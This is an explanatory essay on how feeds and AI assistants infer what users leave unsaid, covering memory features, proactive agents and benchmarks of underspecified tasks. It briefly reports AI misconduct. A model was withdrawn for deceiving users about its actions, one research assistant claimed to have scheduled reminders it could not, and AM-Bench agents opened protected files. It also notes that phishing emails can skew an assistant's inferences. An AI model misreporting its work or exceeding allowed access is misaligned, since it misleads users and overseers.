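Agarwal and colleagues prove that this method works with enough data if certain assumptions hold. One is that the content of a session doesn't depend on the timing of the person's earlier visits, which would be hard to guarantee in a feed that constantly adapts to its users. They tested the method only on artificial data generated from the same model, so the results show that it can recover the right answer when the model is correct, but not that the model describes real people.

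The model's weakest point is its assumption that whatever keeps people coming back longest is useful to them. It leaves out long-term addiction, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone who has opened an app every morning for years out of habit could look like a very satisfied user, just as a smoker's daily habit could look like evidence that cigarettes are good for them.

### Asking people again

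Several companies have given users new ways to say what they want. TikTok's Manage Topics lets people ask for more or less of broad subjects. Instagram's Your Algorithm shows users the topics it has inferred and lets them change the list. On Threads, people can write a post that begins "Dear Algo" and describe what they want to see. YouTube's Your Custom Feed also accepts a written request, and Netflix followed with an AI discovery tab in November 2026.

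These companies have some of the world's largest records of human behaviour, so their decision to ask users what they want suggests that behaviour doesn't fully show it. But they may have other reasons for asking. For example, a control can make people feel better about a feed even if it changes very little.

There is a theoretical case for such controls. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who tries to steer a feed only by choosing what to engage with. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is easily distracted by a favourite singer. Suppose the singer keeps this person listening for an average of ten songs and calm music for four. If the algorithm is designed to maximise listening, calm music becomes the better recommendation only when the person accepts the singer less than 40% of the time. Each time they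 refuse, they give up some music they would have enjoyed.

Shirali shows that this is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. Everyone else ends up adapting to the algorithm's goal. But users need much less foresight if they can show that they don't want something through a small deliberate effort, such as an extra click. This result depends on the algorithm interpreting the click correctly and responding in the way that best serves its own goal, so a real button might have little effect.

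The evidence on earlier controls is discouraging. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people often struggled to get recommendations that matched what they said they wanted, even with controls. They also note that platforms record far fewer uses of controls than ordinary engagement. Even the film enthusiasts on MovieLens ignored nearly all of the site's prompts for their opinions.

Written requests might work better than older buttons such as "Show less", because they let viewers say whether they dislike the subject, the presenter or the tone. But viewers have to know what to ask for, and there is little public evidence so far on how many people use the newer tools or how well they work.

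Even a clear request doesn't settle what the system should do. Suppose someone asks for more documentaries, then skips most of them to watch prank videos. They may have changed their mind, the documentaries may have been dull, or watching pranks may be the habit they were trying to break. The company still has to decide how to weigh that one request against the person's behaviour across several hundred videos.

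## How does a language model fill the gaps in a request?

A language model often has only the written request, whereas a recommender can also compare the request with the viewer's behaviour across several hundred videos. The model will still turn the traveller's nine words about China in July into a complete itinerary, filling gaps such as hotel price and daily pace with choices that its training has made much more likely than others.

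### Where default guesses come from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which includes guidebooks, trip reports and travel forum threads. To predict this text well, the model has to learn, without being given explicit rules, what people in a given situation usually mean. For example, a first week in China often runs from Beijing to Xi'an to Shanghai, the day normally ends in the same city as the hotel, and advice to foreigners tends to mention visas. The model can also use details that the user didn't intend as information. A request in German makes a German passport more likely, and "for me" makes a solo trip slightly more likely.

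A model trained only to predict text may follow a request with a joke or another question, because the next post on a forum might be either. Developers therefore train it further, using judgements by people or other AI systems about which answers are better. This makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer the judges prefer. It also affects how the model fills gaps, such as what price of hotel it suggests when the user hasn't mentioned a budget.

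A language model tends to fill gaps in a request with what the majority prefers. Suppose 100 judges compare two travel plans, one with mid-range hotels and one with hostels, and 70 prefer the hotels. A model that reflected the judges' preferences would suggest hostels 30% of the time, but a model trained to maximise approval does best by suggesting hotels every time. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its starting point, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

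Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, describe a related problem with a popular training method. The model writes a group of answers, each answer receives a reward, and the method strengthens or weakens each one according to

(reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

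In an example from researchers at Apple, answers for the majority of users get an average reward of about 0.8 and answers for a minority get about 0.3, perhaps because the minority wants something harder to write. An answer that gets 0.5 from a minority user is much better than usual for that user, but training will discourage it if the average for the mixed group is 0.7. The researchers instead compared each answer with the usual rewards for people with similar preferences. This raised a model's accuracy from 63.8% to 65.8% when it had to pick which of four films a MovieLens user watched next. The gain is small, and the method works only if the developer can tell which group a user belongs to.

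A default guess therefore describes a typical person among those who wrote the training text and judged the answers. This works well for wants that are too obvious to mention, since nearly every traveller wants a bed. It is not much help with the passport, and it helps only somewhat with the budget, because some budgets are more common than others but none is safe to assume.

### Treating the request as evidence

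The words of a request can make some intents more likely than they would otherwise be. Bayes' rule gives the standard way to combine this evidence with what is typical:

P(intent | request, context) ∝ P(request | intent, context) × P(intent | context)

The last term is how common each intent is in this situation before anyone reads the request, and a default guess relies on it. The term before it is how likely a person with that intent is to write this request. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each intent is the product of its two terms, divided by the sum of these products across all possible intents.

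A language model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) notes that the way models adapt to the text they are given can be loosely interpreted as Bayesian updating. The rule is still a useful standard because it shows what a good guess should take into account.

Implicature is meaning that a speaker conveys without saying it. If someone replies to an invitation with "I have a lot of work to do", they have declined, although they mentioned only work. The philosopher Paul Grice explained this by assuming that people in a conversation cooperate. Listeners expect a reply to be relevant and to contain enough information, so they look for a meaning that fits those expectations.

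Suppose a colleague says that some of the guests at a dinner are vegetarian. This would be true even if all of them were, but then the colleague would probably have said so. Suppose also that "all" and "only some" were equally likely beforehand, and that the colleague would say "some" 10% of the time if all the guests were vegetarian and 80% of the time if only some were. Multiplying each percentage by the prior probability of 0.5 gives 0.05 and 0.40, so the probability that only some are vegetarian is now 0.40/0.45, or 89%.

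Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, tested how well language models handle remarks with an implied purpose. "Will it rain tomorrow?" may come from someone planning their day, "I don't know how to start this assignment" is an indirect request for help, and "That was surprisingly fun" mainly expresses a feeling. They compared models' interpretations of such remarks with people's and found that larger models agreed with people more closely. Participants then rated answers that models had written with and without instructions that made the implied purpose explicit. They found the answers written with these instructions more relevant and better overall. A new group, shown selected pairs side by side, also chose those answers more often.

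This suggests that models can use implied meaning but don't always do so without prompting. The instructions also included some general guidance, which may account for part of the improvement. The researchers wrote the remarks and checked the models' interpretations against those of other people. Most readers may agree on what a real user's odd message means and still be wrong.

### What the traveller's silence implies

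What a person leaves out can be evidence as well. The traveller didn't mention money, and some travellers are more likely than others to leave it out. People with little to spend often say so, and some people with a lot to spend ask for good hotels, while those in the middle may not think of it. The following table uses invented numbers for three possible budgets:

| Budget | Share of typical travellers | Chance of not mentioning money | Product | Probability after the request |
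|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.2 |

The products add up to 0.6, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The traveller's silence raises the probability of a middle budget from 40% to 60%. An assistant that had to guess should choose mid-range hotels, but it would be wrong two times in five.

Now suppose the assistant can search the traveller's email, where it finds that their last four hotel bookings were all for cheap guesthouses:

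| Budget | Probability after the request | Chance of such bookings | Product | Probability after the bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.120 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.024 | 0.16 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.04 |

The best guess is now a low budget instead of a middle one, with an 80% probability of being right. That is a large improvement on the default, but the guess could still be wrong for an ordinary reason. The traveller may have stayed in cheap guesthouses all year to save up for this trip.

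The bookings are stronger evidence if they had separate causes. If a low-budget traveller is three times as likely as a middle-budget one to make any single cheap booking, they are 81 times as likely (3 to the power of 4) to make four unrelated ones. The table uses a ratio of only 15 because people often make several similar bookings for the same reason. If all four came from a single month between jobs, they would be little better as evidence than one. An assistant that treats every booking as independent evidence will be too confident about the traveller's budget.

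The traveller's silence about their budget may also be weaker evidence once the assistant has access to their email. The professionals who wrote instructions for Petridis and colleagues left out what they expected a coworker to work out, and a traveller might likewise not mention a tight budget because the assistant can already see the bookings. If the assistant could infer nothing from the silence, the probability of a low budget would be about 92% instead of 80%.

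### Memory, email and photos

The assistant in this example could improve its guess because it had personal context, the closest thing an assistant has to a viewing history. The simplest kind is a memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has developed. From April 2024, ChatGPT could save notes during a chat, but usually only after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that builds a picture of the user from many past chats. The version released in June 2026 also updates old memories, so that a planned trip is recorded as a past one once its dates have gone by.

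OpenAI demonstrates the effect of memory with a request similar to the one about China. A user is going to Singapore for work in July and asks for help planning a few free days at the end of the trip. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests Marina Bay, Chinatown, Little India and a choice between the botanic gardens and the beach. With memory, it plans a day and an evening at the wildlife parks because the user likes photographing animals. It also calls for strong air conditioning and advises against food stalls on the first night because the user dislikes cramped seating. It then asks for the exact dates and whether the hotel is already fixed, since its memory contained neither.

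According to Glasp, OpenAI's internal tests found that ChatGPT correctly recalled facts about the user 41.5% of the time with the 2024 system, 67.9% with the 2025 system and 82.8% with the newest. The score for following the user's preferences was 71.3%. These tests mostly cover things that users had said in an earlier chat. Remembering those things saves users from repeating themselves, but it is different from inferring something they never said.

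Google has access to much more than conversations. In January 2026 it released Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its Gemini assistant use a person's Gmail, photos, YouTube history and searches. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google's Josh Woodward (2026) describes asking Gemini about tyres for the family minivan. Gemini found the right size and suggested some all-weather tyres, referring to photos of the family's road trips to Oklahoma. When he needed the number plate at the counter, Gemini found it in a photo.

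A person's email and photos usually contain far more than a model can process at once, even though Gemini 3 can take in about a million tokens (words or parts of words). Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) calls this the "context packing problem". The system has to search for the information that seems relevant and give the model only that. If someone asks for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip, it looks for the hotel reservation and flight times, then for earlier restaurant bookings that might show what they like.

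Venkatachary also gives an unusually frank list of mistakes:

- **Applying a taste where it doesn't belong:** someone who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops.
- **Treating a passing need as a lasting one:** someone with a marathon coming up asks about socks and sees only running socks.
- **Confusing people:** heavy metal tickets that someone bought for a brother become evidence of their own taste.
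- **Missing what happened next:** someone returns a book the day after buying it, and Gemini recommends the sequel.
- **Missing a change in someone's life:** Gemini suggests an anniversary dinner with a former partner.

Woodward adds the example of a parent with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. The photos suggest that the parent loves golf, but they took them because they love their son, who plays. A recommender that misreads why someone watches baking videos may still pick an acceptable next video, but misreading the photos could leave the parent with an unwanted holiday at a golf resort.

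TikTok predicts how a user will respond to a video from records of how they responded to other videos. An assistant that plans a trip using someone's email archive has less direct evidence, because a hotel receipt isn't a response to an itinerary and the assistant has to work out what it implies. But an inbox, unlike a viewing history, may contain the reason for a choice. For example, an email in which the user told a friend "never again" about last summer's hostel is more informative than the booking record.

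### A profile built from what is on the screen

Shaikh and colleagues built a research system that uses more personal context. It monitors what a person does on their computer and writes short statements about them, each with a confidence score. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, it might record that the user has been invited to a friend's wedding (confidence 1.0) and that they need to buy or rent a suit (confidence 0.4).

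The system first checks each observation for anything the user wouldn't expect it to keep, such as bank details, and is meant to discard it. A language model then explains what the rest suggests about the user, turns this into statements and rates its confidence in them. Next, the system searches for earlier statements on the same subject and revises them. When one of the researchers kept looking at ice cream recipes while writing, the system recorded this with a confidence of 6 out of 10. After the researcher sent some recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the system changed the statement to "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised the confidence to 10.

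The language model also estimates how quickly each statement will go out of date. When the system searches its records, it adjusts the relevance of each statement as follows:

adjusted relevance = relevance × e^(−2αt)

Here t is the statement's age in days and α sets how quickly its relevance fades. With α at 0.1, a statement keeps 82% of its relevance after one day and 37% after five. With α at 0.6, it keeps 30% after one day and almost nothing after five. A passing activity, such as fixing a particular bug, should get a higher α than a fact such as the user's occupation. This is meant to avoid mistaking a passing interest for a lasting taste, but it works only if the language model can distinguish the two.

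To test the system, 18 people gave it their last 200 emails and judged whether each statement in a sample of its output was true. They agreed with 76% of the statements, and with all of those with the highest confidence. The statements ranged from safe (one person knew that investments can lose money) to more perceptive (another was annoyed by notifications from a particular website).

A system can score well on accuracy by stating the obvious, so the accuracy figure is less impressive than it sounds. A simpler version that looked at each email in isolation was right 74% of the time, which was not significantly different from the full system's accuracy. But people preferred the full system's statements in about 62% of comparisons, and its confidence scores were more informative.

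Even the evidence on confidence is mixed. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for true and 0 for false), so lower is better. The system scored 0.17, but it would have scored about 0.18 if it had given every statement a confidence of 76%. The statements it was surest about were reliable, but most of its scores can't have been much more informative than a constant 76%.

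In a second study, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. It learned silently on the first day, then began to make suggestions and carry some of them out. Participants judged 79% of its statements to be true, and gave a quarter of its suggestions one of the top two ratings on a seven-point scale. One person received a schedule for moving house that accounted for their roommate, their budget and their worries about the move, even though half of the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. The system detected that another participant enjoyed planning their own travel, so it offered ideas for their honeymoon and left the planning to them.

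About a fifth of the suggestions were on the right track, but the system failed to carry them out. It told one participant that it had scheduled reminders, although it had no way to do so. Its confidence scores were also less accurate than in the email study. Its Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 50% confidence to everything, mostly because its confidence in true statements was too low.

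These studies were small, drew on people with links to the researchers or their institutions, and used language models that are now well out of date. Participants also decided what counted as true. The studies therefore show that software can infer much that people never told it, but not that its inferences were more accurate than people's knowledge of themselves. The best suggestions probably helped because nobody had thought to ask for them.

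### Assistants that don't wait for a request

Companies turned this idea into products in the autumn of 2026. In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger M.G. Siegler (2026) describes several new personal assistants, including Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots, Anthropic's Duet and a start-up's assistant called Instinct. They monitor a person's inbox and calendar and make suggestions without being asked. Siegler thinks this will make them succeed where earlier assistants failed, because people who can ask for anything often can't think what to ask for.

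OpenAI launched dots on 29 September. According to the Japanese version of its announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026) ("Introducing dots"), each dot has its own cloud computer, works around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements among their tasks. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that dots "find ways to help before you ask". For example, if a television drops in price a few weeks after the user buys it, the dot checks whether the shop will match the new price and starts a refund request once the user approves.

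In terms of Bayes' rule, these assistants have only P(intent | context) because there is no request, so they depend entirely on what is typical and what they know about the person. The television is an easy case because almost everyone would like $300 back. It is much harder to judge whether someone wants help with an email argument.

Early reviewers have been positive. The journalist Casey Newton tried several of the new assistants and was most impressed by dots, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). His dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, and helped complete an insurance form by finding the lease and checking budget documents. Siegler reports useful prompts every day, such as reminders to reply before a deadline in someone's message. But two enthusiasts' first impressions don't show how often the suggestions are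 unwanted. Siegler himself warns that people may switch off an assistant that interrupts too often or seems to know too much. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, about an earlier product that sent daily suggestions, says that users might get tips for a project they had already finished.

### Can models infer preferences from someone's history?

*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with logs that 42 people kept of their meals, work, exercise, shopping and other activities for four to six weeks. The participants also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, each with four options. The researchers gave the logs to 54 language models, including some of the newest, and asked them to predict the answers. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

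With a full log, 55.0% of the best model's predictions were correct. Other models, including later ones, may do better, but the best result was only 73.2% even when the models were given a profile of the person and a deliberately vague summary of that person's survey answers.

The test was also easier than real life in one respect. A language model had written about half of the events in each log and added clues to the person's preferences to some of them. When the researchers removed these clues, accuracy fell by three to six percentage points in the condition with the most help.

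Zhang and colleagues conclude that behaviour helped the models much more than people's descriptions of themselves. The experiment doesn't quite show that watching people is better than asking them, because the models received the profile only after they had the full log. The comparison therefore measures what the profile added to the log, not how much it would help alone. The correct answers also came from asking people, who could all answer without keeping a diary for a month.

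Preferences also change, so a long history contains many that are out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys working through ideas by answering questions. She then becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice, but never says so. If she then asks whether being respected matters more than being liked, and the assistant replies with questions, it has correctly remembered her old preference but given her the wrong kind of answer.

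The researchers generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. In some cases an event in the user's life changed a preference, and the user mentioned the event but not the change. Models had to choose which of five responses would suit the user now. The best of 25 models got 52.8% right, and ten did worse than the 20% expected from random guessing. When a preference had changed, every model that chose wrongly picked the outdated option more often than chance would predict. Two of the newest models improved by 11 to 22 percentage points when the researchers added one sentence stating the change.

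The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models all got wrong without seeing the conversations. An assistant that knew only that something had happened to a person would also usually be right to assume that their tastes were the same. To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks and found that only 17.5% of the planned experiences participants reported, such as trips and new activities, led to large changes in several related preferences. The assistant would still be wrong about people whose tastes had changed, but they could prevent this by mentioning the change in one sentence.

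A model may also infer a preference correctly and then use it at the wrong time, as with the coffee shops in Australia. *OP-Bench* (2026) finds that systems with memory often retrieve facts about the user that are irrelevant to the question. The models then give these memories more weight than the question, even after adjusting for length. They also use more deferential language and tend to answer related questions in the same way. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) tests a two-step approach. The model first labels each past conversation "Apply" or "Suppress", depending on whether the preferences in it are relevant to the new request, and then writes its answer.

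Seeing more of a user's history doesn't always help a model match what that user wants. In *ComPASS* (2026), a test of AI companions that offer social support, access to a user's earlier interactions helped all of the large models match that user's preferences, but it made the general-purpose small models worse. A small model that the researchers had trained on long series of interactions did benefit, so training may matter as much as size.

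### The privacy cost

The assistant had to search the traveller's email to infer that they are on a low budget. That inbox may also contain medical results, arguments and messages from people who never agreed to let an AI system process them. One participant in the study by Shaikh and colleagues was surprised that the system had named some of their friends. Another said of the version that watched their screen, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing."

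That system had a step for blocking private material, but participants still flagged 7 of 180 statements from the email study as violations of their privacy. Three of these flags came from someone whose profile included an interest that the system had taken from a phishing email. The mistake was harmless, but it shows that strangers can influence what an assistant infers about its user by sending a message, and they have a reason to do so if the assistant can also spend money.

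Google leaves Personal Intelligence off until the user connects their apps, and says Gemini avoids making assumptions about sensitive subjects such as health unless the user raises them. The company doesn't train its models directly on people's inboxes or photo libraries, but according to Venkatachary, it does train them on prompts and responses, along with the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that Gemini used to produce an answer. Some of an email's contents can therefore still end up in the training data.

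People also have to trust the assistant's motives and honesty. Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a share of transactions, which could give Meta a reason to favour hotels that pay more. The day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it had abandoned a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Dots use the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says behaves much better.

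If someone declines to share their data, the assistant treats them as a typical user until they say otherwise. This may matter little for the China trip, since the traveller can state their budget and which passport they hold in about ten words.

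## How often do language models guess correctly?

Ten extra words from the traveller are worth typing only if the assistant would otherwise guess wrong. To measure how often that happens, researchers usually take a complete request, remove some of its details and give the shortened version to a model. They then score the result against the original. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, write the effect of the missing details as the average of

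S(a(q′), q) − S(a(q), q)

Here q is the complete request, q′ is the shortened one, a(q) is the model's answer to q, and S measures how well an answer meets the complete request. The second term matters because models also make mistakes when they have every detail. If a model gets 80% of the marks on complete requests and 60% on shortened ones, the missing details account for 20 of the 40 points it loses on shortened requests, and the other 20 have different causes.

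The result depends heavily on which details the researchers remove. In one *LHAW* task, an agent has to format a spreadsheet and make the header cells sky blue (#87CEEB). The shortened version gives only the instruction "Change the background color of top-header cells". No agent could work out the colour from that, so failing the task isn't evidence of poor inference. And if the user would have been happy with any colour, the test counts an acceptable result as a failure.

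In another task from the same collection, the researchers deleted the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings. They left in the attendance records, the salary rates and an order to create a payroll file with a column headed "Total Earnings", so most people could infer the missing instruction.

This kind of test also treats the original request as the right answer, so a model gets no credit for finding something the user would have liked better. The test can't cover tastes that nobody has put into words. It therefore tests only the modest claim that models often infer what users leave out.

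### Requirements for a single reply

Yang and colleagues tested three tasks that need only one reply: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each task. Some came from developers' published prompts. A language model proposed the others, by brainstorming or by looking for mistakes in models' answers, and human annotators picked out the important ones. Each test prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, and automatic checks measured how often the replies met all 20. A person who reviewed a sample of the checks agreed with 95.6% of them.

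Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by about 23 percentage points on average. But in 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time:

| Type of requirement | Cases in which models met it at least 98% of the time without being told |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Applies only in some situations | 22.9% |
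| All requirements | 41.1% |

The 41.1% counts only cases where a model met a requirement at least 98% of the time, so it is not the share of guesses that were right. Yang and colleagues also tested health advice and lesson plans, where models met unstated requirements 59.5% of the time on average but reached the 98% level in 25.1% of cases.

Models did best on format, where a default guess, such as putting a summary at the start of an explanation, suits most people. Conditional requirements are harder because the model has to notice when they apply. For example, a weather warning is useful only for some trips. Models may do even worse on these requirements than 22.9% suggests, because the automatic checks counted a requirement as met whenever it didn't apply.

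Models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements in developers' own prompts even when those requirements were left out. Many developers therefore spell out things the model would do anyway. A user who tries to write down everything may also find that the assistant overlooks some of it. Models met 98.7% of requirements when given one at a time, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% when given 19 at once.

Relying on a model's defaults is risky because they can change without warning. When developers replaced one version of a model with another, the rate at which it met a requirement sometimes fell by more than 20%. This happened to 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write product descriptions that were easy to skim. Users who have learned which requirements they can safely leave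 unstated may have to relearn this after an update.

The main results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the percentages are well out of date. The difference between universal and conditional requirements seems more likely to last, because it comes from the requirements themselves.

### Gaps in longer tasks

An assistant that works alone for an hour has more chances to guess wrong, but also more chances to look for the missing information. *LHAW* covers 285 shortened versions of long tasks, which involve office work, software repair and the use of connected apps. Its researchers first had a language model rate each detail in the original tasks from 0 to 1 on two scales. Criticality measures how much damage a wrong value would do, and guessability measures how easily an agent could recover the right one. They then calculated

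priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required name of an output file might score 1 for criticality and 0 for guessability, which gives it the maximum priority of 1. An equally important input file that the agent could find by listing a folder's contents would have a priority of 0.5. The researchers used these priorities to help choose what to remove, so the tests contain more damaging gaps than ordinary requests do.

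They also ran agents several times on each shortened task. They called a missing detail "benign" if the agents reliably filled it in, "divergent" if the results varied, and "outcome-critical" if the agents always failed. Of the 233 shortened versions of office tasks, 15 were benign, 54 divergent and 146 outcome-critical. They set aside the other 18 because deleting the detail had created a different but workable task.

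The following table shows how often models succeeded at least once in three attempts, averaged across the models tested:

| Tasks | Complete request | Shortened request |
|---|---|---|
| Connected apps | 96% | 44% |
| Office work | 66% | 30% |
| Software repair | 91% | 73% |

The researchers chose the mix of easy and hard gaps, so these averages don't measure how often typical requests go wrong. Performance may have dropped least in software repair because the surrounding code often shows what a missing detail has to be. The kind of missing detail also mattered, but its effect varied by setting. With connected apps, models succeeded on 75–92% of tasks that lacked background knowledge but only 31–37% of those that lacked a rule or threshold. In software repair, every model did worst when the goal was incomplete.

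Replacing a detail with vague wording could hurt performance more than deleting it. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 29.6% of the office tasks when the researchers deleted a detail and 19.2% when they replaced it with a phrase such as "a specific shade of blue". They suggest that a vague phrase can lead an agent to make a confident wrong assumption, while a missing detail is easier to notice.

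Impossible guesses don't explain all these failures, because agents in early 2026 also often missed unstated conditions they could have found. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which an agent could discover the conditions by exploring its surroundings. The best model passed 48.3% of them. The scenarios were deliberately harder than they looked, so this isn't a typical success rate either.

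### Finished work can hide a wrong guess

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures separately whether an agent finished a task and whether it broke any rules along the way, which most tests combine. It includes seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version is complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the restrictions are either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times with each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work, for a total of 20,160 runs.

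The researchers judged every run by the complete version of the task, including any restrictions that the agent hadn't seen:

| What was unclear | Finished the task | Obeyed the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
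| Restrictions, ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Restrictions, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals reduced completion by 57.2 percentage points, while unclear restrictions reduced completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0 points.

In one of the tasks, the agent has to find three possible times for a meeting with a customer and draft the invitation. Under the complete request, the agent may not open certain protected files. An agent that opens them can still find three good times and write a good invitation, and someone who reads only the invitation has no reason to suspect a problem. Similarly, a good itinerary wouldn't show that the assistant had emailed the traveller's employer to check their holiday dates. Users can usually spot a wrong guess about the goal more easily, because they get the wrong thing or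 nothing at all.

Yang and colleagues give a formula for how many results someone would have to inspect to have a 95% chance of discovering an unmet requirement:

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − r × v × s)

Here r is the share of requests to which the requirement applies, v is how often the model violates it when it applies, and s is the chance that the person notices a violation. If a requirement applies to 20% of requests and the model violates it half the time, a person who notices every violation needs to inspect 29 results, and a person who notices only half of them needs to inspect 59. When a violation leaves no trace in the finished work, s is zero and no number of inspections is enough.

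Agents are probably better at inferring restrictions than the AM-Bench results suggest. When the researchers removed the ban from the meeting task, they also told the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful" and took the warnings out of the descriptions of the protected files. An agent that followed these instructions broke a rule it could hardly have known about. Even the ambiguous version, which still banned clearly secret material, described the files as relevant to the final submission.

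The researchers also gave no reply when an agent asked for clarification. In one version of a file task, the instructions gave a file's location but left out the goal, which was to count its lines. Asking was sensible, but an agent that stopped to ask would not have finished the task. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of a full reply by replacing every run that contained a question with the same system's results on the complete task. This raised completion from 13.8% to 38.0% when the goal was missing, but raised compliance only from 4.7% to 9.4% when the restrictions were missing, because agents seldom asked about unstated restrictions.

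Missing information did more damage than ambiguous information in AM-Bench, but *LHAW* found the opposite with vague wording. The two studies removed different amounts of information, however. In a sales-report task from AM-Bench, the ambiguous version still told agents where to submit the report, while the version with missing context did not. A vague phrase may help agents if it preserves a useful clue, but may mislead them if it only seems to.

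### A sound answer to a different question

A deep research agent searches for sources many times and then writes a long report with citations. Wen and colleagues studied what people leave out of their questions to these agents by collecting questions from three junior researchers over two weeks. The participants asked about their own work and rewrote any question that got a disappointing answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the original. Of those 176 original questions, 45% omitted a limit on the scope, such as a period or population, 37% omitted a precise technical term, and 33% omitted a preference about the answer. Some omitted more than one of these.

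The participants submitted only questions that had gone badly at first, so 87% is not the share of all research questions that are incomplete. The participants may also have learned the right term or narrowed their interest after reading the first answer. In those cases they could not have written the final question at the start, and it would be unfair to blame the agent for failing to infer it.

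Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing tests and gave both versions to three agents. Removing all three kinds at once reduced the average score by 26–65%, depending on the agent and the test. Missing scope and terminology usually lowered scores more than missing preferences did.

Two medical questions show why some details are easier to guess than others. One was about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsil operation. Without the reference to tonsils, the agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The other was about how the drug methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. Removing "moderate-to-severe" did not change the score, probably because doctors use the drug mainly for serious cases. The agent seems to have made a default guess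 both times, which suited only the eczema question.

Occasionally a vaguer question gets a better answer. When the researchers replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent" in a question about purifying biogas, the answer's score rose from 0.59 to 0.84. Some of these improvements are likely due to chance. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports 469 cases in which a model answered both a complete question and a version that no longer identified its subject. The answer went from right to wrong in 97 cases and from wrong to right in 20.

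The deep research agents didn't become significantly worse at citing sources that supported their claims. A reader could therefore check every reference in the report about bleeding in the lungs and find nothing wrong, even though the report was a poor answer to the question about tonsils.

Wen and colleagues traced where the words in the agents' searches came from, to see how the agents filled the gaps. When the question lacked details, fewer of these words came from the question. In most comparisons, more of them appeared nowhere in the question, the earlier searches or the documents the agent had found. The researchers attribute these words to what the model learned in training. The agents also changed direction more often and found more new documents, but didn't make more use of those documents in later searches. In most runs, they gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

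Some agents did state their assumptions, but this didn't reliably improve their answers. Their scores usually fell further than those of agents that noticed nothing. The researchers explain this by suggesting that agents notice the most serious gaps, which are also the hardest to guess. Stating a wrong assumption could still help a real user, who could correct it, but the tests gave no credit for that.

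### Questions that people really asked

Most of these studies start with a carefully written request and make it worse. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, started with incomplete requests and improved them. They collected 653 questions with pictures from Korean websites. In one, someone had taken a hook off the ceiling and asked how to remove "this". The researchers wrote a second version of each question that included the missing details, in this case that "this" was a metal fitting left behind by the hook. They scored models' answers to both versions against checklists based on answers from the websites:

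| Model | Original question | Question with details added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2% | 43.0% |

These gaps differ from the sky-blue header because the picture often contained the missing information, and people on the websites had answered the questions as originally worded. But adding the details sometimes meant the model no longer had to work them out itself. For example, one user posted a picture from a video game and asked whether there were more than three baby dragons. The new version named the game, the quest and the character who assigns it.

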